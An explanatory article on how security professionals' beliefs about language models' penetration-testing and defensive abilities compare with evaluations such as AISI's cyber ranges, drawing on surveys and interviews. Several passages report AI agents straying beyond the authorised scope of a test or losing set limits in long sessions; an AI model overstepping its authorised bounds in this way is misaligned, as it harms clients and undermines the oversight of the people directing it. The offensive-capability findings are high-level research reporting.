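# What professionals believe language models can do, and what evaluations show

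## Folk theories, evaluations and how to compare them

People who use language models (the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude) at work form beliefs about what the models can do in their field. These beliefs often disagree with the results when researchers test the same models on set tasks. In computer security, for example, *Beyond Automation* (Yu, Zhang and colleagues, November 2026) reported a survey of 167 people with experience of penetration testing, which means attacking an organisation's systems with its permission to find weaknesses. Fewer than half thought a model could do key parts of the job with little or no human checking. On December 1, the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests AI models, announced in *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) that two OpenAI models had broken into its hardest simulated network in every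 completed run.

Both findings could be true. Nearly all the survey respondents use such tools in their own penetration tests and were judging them by that work, whereas AISI gave its models a single goal in a network it had built for the purpose. A manager deciding whether to buy a tool, or how much to worry about attackers who have one, needs to know which finding applies. Beliefs play a large part in such decisions. In *Determinants of LLM-Assisted Decision-Making*, a review of research on decisions people make with a language model's help, Eigner and Händler (2024) list the user's beliefs about how the system works among the significant influences.

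### What a folk theory is

A folk theory is an informal explanation of how something behaves, which people build from experience and hearsay and use to predict what it will do. The idea comes from cognitive science. In a standard example from physics, psychologists found in the early 1980s that many adults think a moving object carries a force inside it that gradually runs out. This contradicts Newton's laws, but people who believe it can still correctly predict that a ball rolling across a carpet will slow down and stop.

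Folk theories are usually about causes, and they have large gaps that people seldom notice in their own theories. A person can also hold two that contradict each other. For example, many people believe both that every species has a fixed essence and that species evolve by natural selection, which requires variation within a species. They feel no conflict until someone compares the two ideas for them.

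Susan Gelman and Cristine Legare discussed folk theories in "Concepts and Folk Theories" (*Annual Review of Anthropology*, 2011). In *An Interview with Susan A. Gelman* (Annual Reviews, 2012), Gelman described essentialism, the assumption that members of a category share a hidden inner nature. She thinks everyone is born with this bias. It helps people learn and sort categories, but she warned against applying it to race and gender. The same way of thinking can therefore work well in some contexts and badly in others.

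Researchers who study how people use computers later adopted the term, mostly for theories about social media feeds, whose operators disclose little about how they choose posts. *First I “like” it, then I hide it* reports ten folk theories of how Facebook chose what people saw, drawn from interviews with 40 users before, during and after they were shown alternative displays of their news feed. In *How People Form Folk Theories of Social Media Feeds*, DeVito, Birnholtz and colleagues (2018) describe the simplest kind of theory, in which a user notices that her feed shows posts by people whose posts she often comments on, and concludes that commenting determines what the feed shows. They interviewed 28 people aged 19 to 25 and had them arrange cards to show how they thought a platform decided who saw their posts. Most of the theories combined several sources of information, and some changed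 much more easily than others.

DeVito and colleagues also argue that people hold folk theories more because they are useful than because they are correct, and that a theory is "good enough" for a user if it helps her reach her goals. They distinguish a folk theory from a mental model, which is a more mechanical blueprint of how the user thinks a system works. A folk theory is looser and includes guiding beliefs about the system as a whole.

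Wash (2010) had already applied the same idea to security in *Folk Models of Home Computer Security*. He identified eight folk models among home computer users, four of viruses and other malicious software and four of the "hackers" who break into computers. People used these models to choose security software, and to decide which expert advice to follow and justify ignoring the rest. Wash argued that botnets, networks of hijacked computers that attackers turn against third parties, are hard to eliminate partly because they exploit gaps in these models. For example, someone who thinks a virus wrecks the computer it infects would have no reason to suspect a machine that still runs well.

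Folk models can be useful despite their gaps. Wash and Rader (2011) argued in *Influencing Mental Models of Security* that even a technically incorrect picture of security can sometimes lead to good behaviour. For example, a user who believes that viruses live only on disreputable websites has a crude theory, but avoiding those sites because of it is still a good habit.

People now form folk theories about language models too. In *Into the black box*, Li, Kim and Lou (2026) analysed focus-group discussions among laypeople and found that participants build theories of chatbots by interpreting terms such as "machine learning", trying a chatbot and reasoning from what happens, and comparing it with familiar objects. These theories then shape how they use chatbots.

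Professionals have an advantage over laypeople because they know the task. A penetration tester can run an exploit (a method of turning a weakness into access) and see whether it works, while a layperson could only judge whether the answer sounded right. But professionals often do not know the model well. They may not know, for example, what the newest version can do or how much more it would achieve with other tools and a larger budget. Their explanations can therefore be folk theories too. In *Six misconceptions about large language models*, Lin (2026) says that "folk" describes the mode of explanation, not the sophistication of the speaker, and that the same researcher can hold both informal and technical accounts. Lin's examples include slogans such as "just autocomplete", which present something true about language models as if it were the whole truth.

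Another belief on Lin's list is that models merely memorise their training data. This has some basis, since models do sometimes reproduce training text word for word. A tester who believes it might check every exploit the model writes before running it, which is sensible whatever the reason. But the same tester might also give a client bad advice by saying that an unusual network is safe from AI-assisted attackers because nobody has published an attack on it.

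### The terms of testing

Lin traces the autocomplete slogan to a confusion between how developers train a model and how the product they build around it behaves. The terms used in testing depend on the same distinction. A language model alone takes in text and returns text. It becomes an agent when software runs it in a loop with tools, executing the model's output as commands and feeding the results back so that the model can act again. This software is called the scaffold, and it supplies the tools, memory and instructions. With different scaffolds, the same model can be the core of two quite different agents.

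An evaluation tests a model on set tasks under stated conditions, with a rule for scoring success. The score depends in part on elicitation, which is testers' efforts to get the model's best performance through prompts, tools, time and computing budget. A low score can mean that the model is weak or that the testers did not try hard enough. *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (Zorz, 2026) reports that, even after its December result, AISI pointed out that better scaffolding, a bigger budget or a person steering the agent could all improve performance.

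Two kinds of evaluation are common in security. A capture-the-flag test, or CTF, is a puzzle that the player solves by finding a hidden string, the flag. A cyber range is a simulated computer network in which a model must carry out a complete multi-step attack. In one range, The Last Ones, the attack takes 32 steps, from initial reconnaissance to full takeover of a company network. AISI estimates that this attack would take humans 20 hours.

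Organisations hire penetration testers to find their security weaknesses. Yu and colleagues point out that in a CTF, the objective and the sign of success are fixed in advance. A penetration tester, by contrast, has to choose which weaknesses to pursue, judge whether the evidence is strong enough to report, and stay inside the part of the network that the client has authorised. A password found halfway through a test may be both a finding and the way into the next machine.

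### The belief gap and the transfer gap

To compare a professional's belief with a test score, one needs a common scale. Let it be the percentage of attempts at some kind of task in which the model succeeds. Write *b* for the ability that the professional believes the model to have, *e* for the evaluation result, and *f* for field performance, which means how well the model does on real work under the conditions in which professionals use it. The professional's error about real work is *b* − *f*. Subtracting *e* and adding it back splits the error in two:

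*b* − *f* = (*b* − *e*) + (*e* − *f*)

The first bracket is the belief gap, the difference between what the professional thinks the model can do and what the test shows. It is negative when the professional rates the model below its test score. The second bracket is the transfer gap, the difference between the model's performance in the test and in real work. It is positive when the model does better in the test.

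The equation separates two problems that need different remedies. Better information about models can close a belief gap but not a transfer gap, which calls for more realistic tests or for adjusting the scores of existing tests downward. The equation is true by arithmetic, so it is not evidence about anyone. The four cases and the numbers in the table are invented.

| Case | *b* | *e* | *f* | Belief gap (*b* − *e*) | Transfer gap (*e* − *f*) | Error about real work (*b* − *f*) |
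|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sceptic | 30 | 80 | 50 | −50 | +30 | −20 |
| Enthusiast | 70 | 60 | 35 | +10 | +25 | +35 |
| Half-hearted test | 55 | 30 | 60 | +25 | −30 | −5 |
| Cancelling gaps | 40 | 85 | 40 | −45 | +45 | 0 |

Someone who had read only the test report would think the sceptic's estimate was 50 points too low, but it is 20 points too low when measured against real work. The enthusiast's estimate is just 10 points above the test score, but the test overstates the model's ability, so the full error is 35 points. In the half-hearted test, the evaluators gave the model a small budget and poor tools. The professional's estimate is far above the resulting score but slightly below what the model can actually do.

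When the gaps cancel, a professional can be right for the wrong reason. Suppose a professional expects the model to succeed in 40 attempts out of 100, and it does. The professional's reason is that models cannot chain several weaknesses into one attack, but the test shows that they can, 85 times out of 100. The model does worse at work because it sometimes strays outside the authorised part of the network and somebody has to stop it. The professional's mistake does no damage until circumstances change. If a new scaffold keeps the agent within bounds, *f* might rise to 75, but the professional will see no cause to revise the 40, because their reason had nothing to do with bounds. A criminal has no authorised scope to respect, so anyone planning a defence on the figure of 40 was already using the wrong *f*.

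A zero in the last column does not by itself show bad reasoning, though. Another professional might expect a test score of 85, subtract 45 points for the difficulties of real networks, and arrive at the same 40. To tell the two people apart, researchers have to ask each for forecasts of both the test score and performance at work, because the one who has misjudged the model will say 40 to both.

Field performance is usually the hardest of the three numbers to get, because someone has to observe real work and score it. Without it, *b* and *e* are still enough to work out what would have to be true for the professional to be wrong. A professional whose belief is below the test score underestimates the model at work only if the transfer gap is smaller than *e* − *b*. If the belief is 40 and the score is 85, a critic who says the professional underestimates the model must argue that the test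 overstates its performance at work by less than 45 points.

### What has to match

The subtraction makes sense only if *b* and *e* concern the same model, task, conditions and date, and are in the same units. The survey and the AISI test use different units. Yu and colleagues report the share of people (44.2%) who thought a model could handle vulnerability analysis alone or with limited checking, whereas AISI's "every completed run" is a share of attempts. Subtracting one from the other is therefore meaningless. To get a value for *b*, researchers have to ask each person surveyed how often the model would succeed.

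The survey asked about tools based on language models in general, so respondents presumably had in mind whatever they were using. AISI tested particular models, and the results depended on which one. The older GPT-5.6 Sol failed every attempt on the same range, so a tester who had said that models could not break into such a network would have been right about that model. A comparison between beliefs and evaluations has to match the scaffold as well as the model, because professionals judge a model through the whole product they use.

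Tasks can share a name and still differ. Penetration tests and cyber ranges both include "post-exploitation", which is what an attacker does after first getting into a system. On AISI's range, it led to one fixed target, an administrator's password hash (a scrambled form of the password). A tester on a client's network has no such target and must decide when to stop.

Conditions include the budget, the tools, the model's safeguards, the defenders and any human help. AISI had disabled the safeguards, and Zorz notes that no human or AI team was responding to the attack. Human help can matter as much as any of the other conditions. In a separate experiment, Yu and colleagues had an agent work alone on a test network, and it never gained a foothold on an internal machine. Of 20 people who used the same model with the same settings, 13 obtained at least one security finding there.

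The date of an opinion matters because models change quickly. In April 2026 AISI reported the first model to complete The Last Ones, a small and weakly defended network, and by December two models had solved a range with stronger defences and no planted way in. A tester who answers a survey in the autumn may give an opinion that was accurate when they formed it in the spring. DeVito (2021), in *Adaptive Folk Theorization as a Path to Algorithmic Literacy on Changing Platforms*, found a similar burden among LGBTQ+ users of social media, who must keep re-evaluating their folk theories because the platforms keep changing. Those users can at least see a changed feed on their screens, whereas a tester who stopped giving a model the hard parts of the job in April gets no sign in December that it can now do them.

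## What security professionals say models can do

Most penetration testers still seem to give models the hard parts of the job. In a survey by Yu and colleagues, 159 of 167 respondents (95.2%) had used a tool based on a language model in a penetration test during the past 12 months, and 150 used one in more than a quarter of their projects. Among the 159 users, 54.1% relied mainly on a general coding agent such as Claude Code, 21.4% on an agent built for penetration testing, and 15.7% on their own agent setup. The other 8.8% mainly used a chatbot.

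The researchers circulated the survey through public security communities and by word of mouth. Respondents were anonymous and unpaid. They had a median of three years' hands-on experience, and 64 (38.3%) did not work in security roles, so some presumably did penetration testing as a sideline, for a course or as a hobby.

### Heavy use and limited trust

The survey divided a penetration test into six activities. For each one, respondents said how often they used a model and chose one of four descriptions of what a model could do: complete the activity alone, lead it with limited human checking, share it with a person who supplies key input, or help a person who does most of the work. The table shows three of the activities.

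| Activity | Use a model in at least 26% of cases | Think a model can do it alone or with limited checking |
|---|---|---|
| Analysing vulnerabilities and choosing what to attack | 92.9% | 44.2% |
| Extending an attack after getting in | 81.9% | 38.4% |
| Verifying vulnerabilities and their impact | 79.5% | 36.8% |

Use was also high for writing and running exploits (90.3%), and 52.5% of respondents used models this often for all six activities.

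The two columns are consistent, because a tester can ask a model for ten possible lines of attack and still decide which one to use. Unfamiliarity with models does not explain the doubts, since 57.1% of the 77 people who frequently used models to extend an attack still said that this activity needed a person for key decisions or for most of the work.

How much people use a model is also a poor guide to how good they think it is. When Yu and colleagues asked users what kept them from using models more, 47.8% chose cost, quotas and other resource limits, 36.5% chose the models' capability and reliability, and 33.3% chose rules about data and compliance. A tester whose client forbids sharing data with outside services may rarely use a model and still think highly of it.

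The 44.2% figure also does not necessarily reflect a low opinion of models. Someone who thinks a model analyses vulnerabilities correctly nine times out of ten might still choose "share it with a person", because acting on a wrong answer could take down a client's server.

### Problems at different levels of delegation

Respondents could also name up to two problems they met most often. The most common choice, at 39.6% of users, was poor handling of complex environments and state, meaning that the model has trouble keeping track of things like login sessions, passwords it has found, and the chain of machines through which it reaches a target. Next, 37.1% said that models misunderstood the environment or what to attack, and 30.8% said that the models' exploits did not work. Wrong technical judgements and straying beyond the agreed scope or safety limits each got 27.0%.

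The answers varied with how people worked. Yu and colleagues distinguished four ways of dividing the work between a person and a model. In local assistance, the person runs the test and asks the model for a command or an explanation. In subtask delegation, the person gives the model one task at a time. In joint decision-making, the person and the model develop the plan together. In goal-level delegation, the person sets the goal, scope and constraints, and the agent plans and carries out many steps under supervision.

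| Problem named | Local assistance (18 people) | Subtask delegation (27) | Joint decisions (54) | Goal-level delegation (60) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong technical judgements | 16.7% | 18.5% | 27.8% | 33.3% |
| Exploits that do not work | 38.9% | 37.0% | 38.9% | 18.3% |
| Misunderstanding the environment or what to attack | 55.6% | 33.3% | 42.6% | 28.3% |
| Poor handling of complex environments and state | 38.9% | 59.3% | 46.3% | 25.0% |
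| Straying beyond scope or safety limits | 5.6% | 25.9% | 16.7% | 43.3% |
| Few or no problems | 5.6% | 0.0% | 5.6% | 15.0% |

Of the 60 people who delegated whole goals, 26 mentioned the model straying out of bounds, compared with 17 of the 99 others. The difference is unlikely to be due to chance. An obvious reason for it is that a model that only suggests commands cannot scan the wrong network by itself. Another reason, according to one respondent, is that in a long session the software compresses earlier text to save space and can lose the limits the tester set at the start. The model also sometimes fails to follow limits that are still there.

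Yu and colleagues conclude that concerns shift from technical problems towards control as models take on more of the work. The table is weaker evidence for this than it looks, because each column describes different people. Some testers may delegate whole goals because models already work well on their kind of target, which would also explain why that group has the most people with few or no problems. Testers could also choose only two answers, so those who picked scope had one choice left, and failed exploits could be just as common under goal-level delegation but get fewer mentions. And complaints about wrong technical judgements were most common in the group that delegated most.

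### What a model can do and what it may do

Yu and colleagues then asked respondents to suppose that models were technically able to complete a whole penetration test on their own. Even then, 142 of the 167 (85.0%) would keep a person involved.

This appears to be a belief about what people should allow models to do, since the question takes their ability as given. It can be called a permission belief, as distinct from a capability belief, which is about what models can do. A test result can refute a capability belief, but a permission belief also depends on how much damage a mistake would do, who would answer for it, and what the client or the law requires. For example, many companies require two signatures on a large payment even when they don't doubt either signer's ability to read an invoice.

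Respondents' reasons show that the 85% mixes both kinds of belief. Of the people who would keep a human involved, 65.5% cited control of risk and safety limits, which fits a permission belief well enough. But 53.5% cited checking the results and their reliability, 40.8% cited attack decisions and understanding the environment, and 27.5% cited managing complex environments. These answers are strange given the question, because a model that could complete the whole test would presumably understand the environment. Some respondents must have rejected the supposition that a model could complete the test, or taken "technical ability" to mean that it could break in but not reliably.

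Even the concern about risk is partly about capability. One respondent's team had slowed its move to full automation because current models can be aggressive and hard to control, especially in long tasks where the client's business has to keep running. Staying within limits is an ability that testers can measure. If an agent did so through thousands of trial runs, this respondent might well let it work alone. The same result would not persuade someone who wants a named person to be accountable to the client.

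Answers about present work are similarly ambiguous. Among users, 86.8% said their current tools still required some human intervention, most often at key decision points, and 74.8% did substantial checking before building on a model's output. "Required" could mean that the model would fail without help or that the firm requires a sign-off.

A dispute over XBOW, a commercial AI system for penetration testing, shows how an argument can confuse what a system can do with what it is allowed to do. XBOW reached the top of a leaderboard on HackerOne, where people report security flaws to companies for rewards, and its makers called it fully autonomous. Mayoral-Vilches (2025), in *Cybersecurity AI*, objected that XBOW's staff had reviewed its findings before submitting them. But they did so to comply with HackerOne's policy on automated tools, so the review at least partly reflects what the platform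 permitted. Mayoral-Vilches, who works on a competing system, holds that a system is not fully autonomous if a person can veto any of its actions. By that definition, even a system that never made a mistake would not be fully autonomous if a client insisted on approving its reports.

A survey could separate the two beliefs by asking how often the model would succeed at a task unsupervised, and how often it would have to succeed before the respondent would let it try. A tester who answers 90% to the first question and 99% to the second thinks highly of the model but will still keep a person involved.

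### Analysts and reverse engineers

Defenders describe models much as penetration testers do. Many large organisations have a security operations centre (SOC), a team that watches their systems for attacks and works out which software alerts are real. *From Chasing Ghosts to Missed Attacks* (Thurner, Jost and colleagues, 2026) reports interviews with 25 SOC staff from 17 organisations, held between January 2025 and April 2026. The interviews focused on general-purpose models such as ChatGPT and Gemini, but not on any particular version.

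Each participant placed possible uses of a model on a grid by how much difference they would make and how feasible they were. Report writing came out high on both. Participants thought help with analysing incidents would also be valuable, but that models were not ready for it.

The researchers recorded whether each claim came from experience or expectation. Some of the firmest doubts were about uses that people had imagined but not tried. "You cannot roll the dice when generating alarms," one participant said of one such use. Accounts from experience were more mixed. One team ran a model on more than 300 emails that had got past its spam filter, and its analyst was pleasantly surprised by how well the model spotted phishing. A manager elsewhere found that a model kept flagging the nightly backups as possible data theft because nobody had told it they were routine.

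About half the participants blamed unreliable output on this sort of missing context. One pointed to "the inability of the SOC to feed the LLM with the correct data". If they are right, some apparent beliefs about models are actually beliefs about scaffolds and data. The complaint about backups, for example, might disappear once the model can read the backup schedule.

Participants also disagreed about whether to let a model act on an alert. One analyst thought it too risky. Another said that wrongly locking an account did little harm, since an administrator could unlock it the next day, and that acting late was worse. The security chief of a company with more than 150,000 employees had already automated part of the response to "impossible traveller" alerts, which occur when an account logs in from two distant places within an implausibly short time. Participants could disagree about what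 to let a model do even if they agreed on how often it is wrong.

Online discussions follow a similar pattern. *Like a Hammer, It Can Build, It Can Break* (Nath, Huang and colleagues, 2026) analysed 892 Reddit posts about security work from December 2022 to September 2025. Posters talked most about using models to sort alerts and respond to incidents, but when they described tools they had adopted, they focused more on lower-risk tasks that they could easily check. They rarely reported giving a model full control of an incident response.

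Singh, Tariq and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs in the SOC*, studied analysts' behavior rather than their stated opinions. They examined 3,090 queries that 45 analysts at the security firm eSentire sent to an early version of GPT-4 between May 2023 and March 2024. About 31% of the queries concerned computer commands, typically asking what one did, and 22% asked for help with writing. Only about 4% asked for a verdict, such as whether something was malicious. Singh and colleagues infer that analysts use models to make sense of evidence and prefer to make the decisions themselves.

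That may be true, but analysts would have asked for few verdicts under this setup anyway. The model had no access to the firm's systems or the internet, and analysts could not give it confidential data, so it often lacked the evidence for a verdict. The model also often flagged suspicious behaviour when it explained a command, so an analyst who asked only what a command did could get something close to a verdict.

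*Decompiling the Synergy* (Basque, Doria and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 153 people in 2024 and 2025 who had used models for reverse engineering, which means working out what a program does without its original source code. Students made up 43.1% of the sample. Most respondents (67.8%) found models occasionally beneficial, 25.2% found them highly advantageous and 7.0% found them unhelpful. They liked using models to explain code and give variables readable names, but complained of misleading answers and of worse results on code that was large, highly mathematical or deliberately obscured.

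Most of them (85.6%) mainly used OpenAI's GPT models. The survey results do not specify versions, but *Potential and Challenges of Large Language Models for Reverse Engineering* (2025), a review of research in the field, lists GPT-4o as the default model in the study by Basque and colleagues. "Occasionally beneficial" may also obscure a difference between novices and experts. In an experiment the same researchers ran with 48 of the respondents, help from a model roughly doubled novices' rate of understanding the code, while experts gained little.

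### Five recurring beliefs

Five beliefs recur in these studies and in what practitioners publish. All of them imply predictions, but some need more precise wording before a test could contradict them.

1. Models assist but do not work alone. In Mayoral-Vilches's words, the AI is "a powerful assistant, not an autonomous hacker". The belief is older than ChatGPT. Happe (2025), in *On the Surprising Efficacy of LLMs for Penetration-Testing*, recounts a study by Mirsky and colleagues, first released in 2021, which surveyed experts and concluded that AI was not mature enough to carry out attacks without human supervision. The belief is testable if "alone" means without help, as opposed to without anyone's approval. It would be wrong if an agent by itself found as many real weaknesses, and got as far into a network, as the same agent working with a skilled tester.

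2. Models solve puzzles, not real networks. The security consultancy Include Security took this view after one of its staff entered a capture-the-flag competition and watched Claude Opus 4.6 solve almost every challenge. In Include Security's *CTFs in the AI Era* (2026), the writer says that "the jump from automated CTF to automated pentesting remains big". One reason is that an apparent flaw in a client's system may be intentional, such as a page that is supposed to be public. People who hold this belief already accept the high CTF scores, so higher ones will not change their minds. It would take a model that did about as well in authorised tests of live networks, with the clients confirming its findings.

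3. Models recognise only known kinds of weakness or attack. One engineer told Thurner and colleagues that a model cannot detect the most sophisticated groups because they use "their own tools that no one has seen before". The belief depends on what counts as a kind. Happe describes how OpenAI's o3 found a previously unknown flaw in the Linux kernel in 8 runs out of 100, after a researcher had told it to look for a familiar type of memory error. This refutes the claim that models can find only known bugs. To refute the stricter claim, a model would have to find a type of flaw, or detect a type of attack, that nobody had described before its training. Even if the stricter claim is true, it may not limit attackers much. Happe argues that penetration testing itself is often pattern-matching, because most large companies manage their accounts with the same Microsoft system and the same mistakes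 recur.

4. Models lose track in complex environments. This was the most common complaint in the survey by Yu and colleagues, and the reverse engineers' complaint about large programs is similar. It is testable, but a simple comparison of short and long attacks would not be enough. Suppose that each step of a 32-step attack succeeds 95% of the time and that any failure ends the attempt. The whole attack will then succeed only 19% of the time, even if the model never loses track of anything. The belief predicts something more specific, which is that a step fails more often late in a long session than the same step would early on. If the success rate per step stayed level as networks and sessions grew, the belief would be wrong.

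5. Judgement and scope need a person. This combines a capability belief with a permission belief. Researchers can test whether people are better than models at rating the severity of a flaw or staying within scope, by counting the errors of each. No score can settle who should be responsible when something goes wrong, which was a worry for several of the managers whom Thurner and colleagues interviewed. The belief also has a practical version, that a supervisor will keep the model in bounds. There is already evidence against this: in the controlled experiment by Yu and colleagues, 15 of the 20 testers who worked with a model went out of scope, compared with 2 of the 20 who worked without one.

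### How far to trust the surveys

None of these samples represents a whole profession. In Yu and colleagues' survey, 160 of the 167 responses came from internet addresses in mainland China, where the available models and the rules on using them may differ from those elsewhere. Thurner and colleagues spoke mostly to Western Europeans, and Nath and colleagues could not verify their posters' occupations. The samples are also small. Even if Yu and colleagues had sampled at random, the 44.2% figure would have a margin of error of about eight points either way. For the 18 people who used models only for local assistance, the margin would be more than 20 points.

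The samples also over-represent people who use models. Thurner and colleagues excluded three volunteers who had no experience with them, Basque and colleagues surveyed only users, and the eSentire analysts opted in. People who tried a model and gave up, or who refused to try one, are mostly missing. Respondents' views are therefore probably more favourable to models than those of the profession as a whole, which makes their doubts more notable. But many of the respondents who say the work needs a skilled person are skilled workers themselves, so they have an interest in the answer.

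The studies' questions are too different for their results to show a trend over time. A reverse engineer who calls a tool "occasionally beneficial", a SOC analyst who calls it "feasible" for reports, and a penetration tester who says that it needs a human partner could all have the same opinion of it. None of the studies included a question about how often a model would succeed at a defined task, so none provides a value for *b*, the believed success rate.

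Most of the evidence also consists of what people said or typed on one occasion. *A Sociotechnical, Practitioner-Centered Approach to Technology Adoption in Cybersecurity Operations* (2026), whose researchers worked inside a live SOC, notes that earlier studies had not observed adoption as closely. Few studies return to the same people, and Thurner and colleagues learned of one change in practice almost by accident. An engineer whose SOC was testing models for writing reports said in the interview that the quality might not satisfy customers, and later told them that the system was in everyday use.

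CSIRO, the Australian research agency, plans a longer study of the eSentire analysts. According to its *AI cybersecurity study*, it will examine two years of their queries and compare them with the analysts' own accounts. The longer study will still cover their use of ChatGPT-4, so it can show how people adjust to one model over time, but not how soon they notice that a newer one can do more.

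## How professionals form beliefs about models

Few professionals set out to measure what a model can do. They ask whichever model they have for something, draw a conclusion from the answer, hear what colleagues think, and at some point try again. Errors can enter at each step and make models look weaker or stronger than they are, even to a careful person.

### The model at hand

In April 2026 Andrej Karpathy, a founding member of OpenAI who later led AI at Tesla, posted on X about "a growing gap in understanding of AI capability". Axios' *The three realities of AI* attributes the gap partly to many people basing their view on a single session with the free version of ChatGPT.

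Simon Willison (2026), a programmer who writes about AI tools, quoted a post that compared two OpenAI products. The free voice mode fumbled very simple questions, while the company's most expensive coding agent, Codex, could spend an hour restructuring a whole code base, or find and exploit weaknesses in computer systems. Someone who had used only one of the two would have a badly wrong idea of the other. Willison added that the voice mode ran on a much older and weaker model than people would expect. When a user asked when its knowledge ended, it gave a date two years in the past.

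This error makes people underestimate the best models, and many people could make it. About one in 18 of ChatGPT's weekly users paid for it in mid-2026, according to Axios' *Haves, have-nots and know-nots*. Penetration testers are probably less likely than most to make the error, since few of the users Yu and colleagues surveyed relied mainly on a chatbot. But the managers who approve their tools may well be thinking of a chatbot.

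Even a professional who pays for the best product on sale may not have the best model. When Axios described the market that summer, Anthropic was restricting Mythos, its strongest model for security work, to a small number of trusted organisations. OpenAI had first released its Sol model only to selected partners. Such limits help keep dangerous abilities away from attackers, but they also prevent most professionals from checking a developer's claims. Daniel Stenberg leads development of curl, a data-transfer program included with macOS and Windows. He signed a contract for access to Mythos in spring 2026, then waited weeks without getting it. In *Mythos finds a curl vulnerability*, Stenberg (2026) eventually reported that the model had found a single vulnerability in curl's code.

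A professional who tests the best publicly available model every week can still underestimate what restricted models can do. This matters little to someone choosing a tool, who only needs to know about models they can buy, but it matters when planning defences for the next two years, because attackers may have something similar to the restricted models by then.

### What people ask of it

Karpathy gave two reasons why models had improved so much at programming. A computer can check the result, for example by running tests, so programming suits reinforcement learning, which trains a model by rewarding success. Businesses also pay well for programming, so AI companies concentrate on it. Writing and advice are harder to score. Someone who uses a top model to polish emails may see little change between versions and conclude that progress has slowed, while a programmer using the same model sees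 it do work that models couldn't do a few months earlier.

The programmer can make the opposite mistake, by expecting equally good results on work that can't be checked automatically. In penetration testing, running an exploit shows whether it gives access, but no automatic test shows whether a weakness matters to the client. A tester who has mostly used models to write exploits might expect too much of them in judging severity, and one who has mostly used them for reports might underestimate their ability to write exploits.

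Skill in using models also affects what people see them do. Axios cites a March 2026 report in which Anthropic found that experienced users attempt harder tasks and succeed more often. If practice is the reason, a newcomer's first few attempts show less than the model can do. But perhaps people who got poor results gave up, and only those whose work suits models became experienced. In that case, a newcomer's poor results might accurately reflect how well the model suits their work.

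People also ask for things that a particular product cannot do. O'Brien, Alves and colleagues (2025), in *User Misconceptions of LLM-Based Conversational Programming Assistants*, looked for signs of this in WildChat, a public collection of about a million conversations with a free chatbot from April 2023 to May 2024. The chatbot used OpenAI's GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 models but could not browse the web, run code or remember earlier conversations. From a random sample of 500 conversations involving Python code, they compiled a set of 50 in which at least two researchers saw a possible misconception. In 20 of these, the user seemed to expect the chatbot to open a web address or know what was on a page. In 14, the user wanted it to find errors that may appear only when a program runs.

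One user gave a chatbot a link to a dataset and asked for a program to detect fractures in the images. The chatbot had no web access, so it wrote the program without knowing how the data was organised. The user had overestimated the product. If the program failed, they might have blamed the model and then underestimated what it could do with web access.

The counts are rough. When three other team members labelled some of the same conversations, their agreement with the original labels was modest. A user who writes "remove all errors" may just be wording a prompt that way, without thinking that the chatbot runs the code. The conversations are also anonymous, so the researchers could not tell how many users were professional programmers.

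O'Brien and colleagues point out that whether a belief is a misconception depends on the tool, the date and the subscription. In 2023 OpenAI gave GPT-4 a tool for running Python, at first only for paying subscribers who switched it on. A person who believed the model could run code could therefore be right in ChatGPT and wrong in WildChat on the same day, even though both used the same model. A programmer who learned in 2023 that a chatbot could not open links or run code may have been right then, but would badly underestimate a coding agent if they still believed it now. To avoid this confusion, Lin recommends always specifying the tools and surrounding software when describing what a model can do.

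### From one answer to the next

Nobody can try a model on every task, so people generalise from the answers they have seen. Vafa, Rambachan and Mullainathan (2024), in *Do Large Language Models Perform the Way People Expect?*, introduced the term "human generalization function" for how people do this. For any pair of questions, the function gives the probability that a person, after seeing a model's answer to one, assigns to the model answering the other correctly.

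Researchers asked people on an online survey platform how likely a language model was to answer a question correctly. Each person then saw how a model had answered a different question and could revise their estimate. The survey produced 18,972 such examples, using questions from 79 sets of test problems in subjects ranging from law to logic puzzles.

Most randomly chosen pairs of questions did not change people's beliefs, so the researchers increasingly picked pairs that seemed likely to. They also trained BERT, a small language model, to predict when people would change their minds. It did so fairly well, which suggests that people generalise in consistent ways. According to BERT's predictions, people are more likely to revise a belief after a wrong answer (46%) than after a right one (32%), which tends to push beliefs down.

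Generalising can also make people overconfident, so that a more capable model does worse in use. Vafa and colleagues give the example of two models that can both do all arithmetic. Model A can do nothing else, while model B can also do multivariable calculus but not the simpler single-variable kind. A user correctly concludes that A is good only for arithmetic, but decides that B is good at mathematics in general and uses it for all three subjects, including the single-variable calculus it can't do.

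Suppose that there are 100 questions in each subject. The user gives A 100 questions and it answers them all correctly. The user gives B 300 questions and it answers 200 correctly. If each right answer adds 1 to a model's value to the user and each wrong answer subtracts *c*, then A is worth 100 and B is worth 200 − 100*c*. B is the better choice if *c* is less than 1, and A is better if *c* is greater than 1. If *c* is 5, the user would be better off with no model than with B. Yet B can do everything that A can, and would be at least as useful to someone who knew its limits.

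Vafa and colleagues looked for this effect in eight real models. They assumed that people use a model when their confidence *b* that it will answer correctly is high enough to justify the risk. If a wrong answer does α times as much harm as a right answer does good, using the model is worthwhile when *b* ≥ α/(1 + α). The threshold is 50% when α is 1, and 99% when α is 99. They used BERT to predict people's beliefs, then scored how well those predictions matched each model's actual answers, giving wrong answers more weight as α rose.

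At the 50% threshold, GPT-4, the most capable of the eight models, had the best score (0.569 out of 1) and Alpaca, a much smaller model, had the worst (0.466). At 99%, Alpaca had the best score (0.392) and GPT-4 the worst (0.379), probably because GPT-4's many right answers raised people's confidence in its wrong ones too.

The difference at 99% is tiny, though. At that threshold the score mostly measures how much people doubt the answers a model gets wrong, and they doubted GPT-4's only about one percentage point less than Alpaca's. The models are also old, and people saw just one answer before they revised their belief. The study is better evidence that people generalise in predictable ways than that stronger models do worse in practice.

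Dreyfuss and Raux (2024) suggest in *Human Learning about AI* that the pattern arises because people judge a model much as they would judge a person. Someone who fails an easy sum will probably fail a hard one, but a model may not. An early version of ChatGPT got 82% of 414 school mathematics problems right, compared with 67% for people, and it did no better on the problems people found easy than on the hard ones. Participants still expected it to do worse on problems that are hard for people. When they saw it fail, they lowered their expectations more if the problem was easy.

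The same habit can lead people to use a model for everything or for nothing. In another experiment, Dreyfuss and Raux gave participants two sets of problems, one on which people did better and one on which the AI did. After 60 rounds of choosing between a person and the AI and seeing the result, participants decided which to use for each set. When the AI had a name and answered in a humanlike way, 34% chose it for both sets, compared with 15% when the researchers presented it as a "black box".

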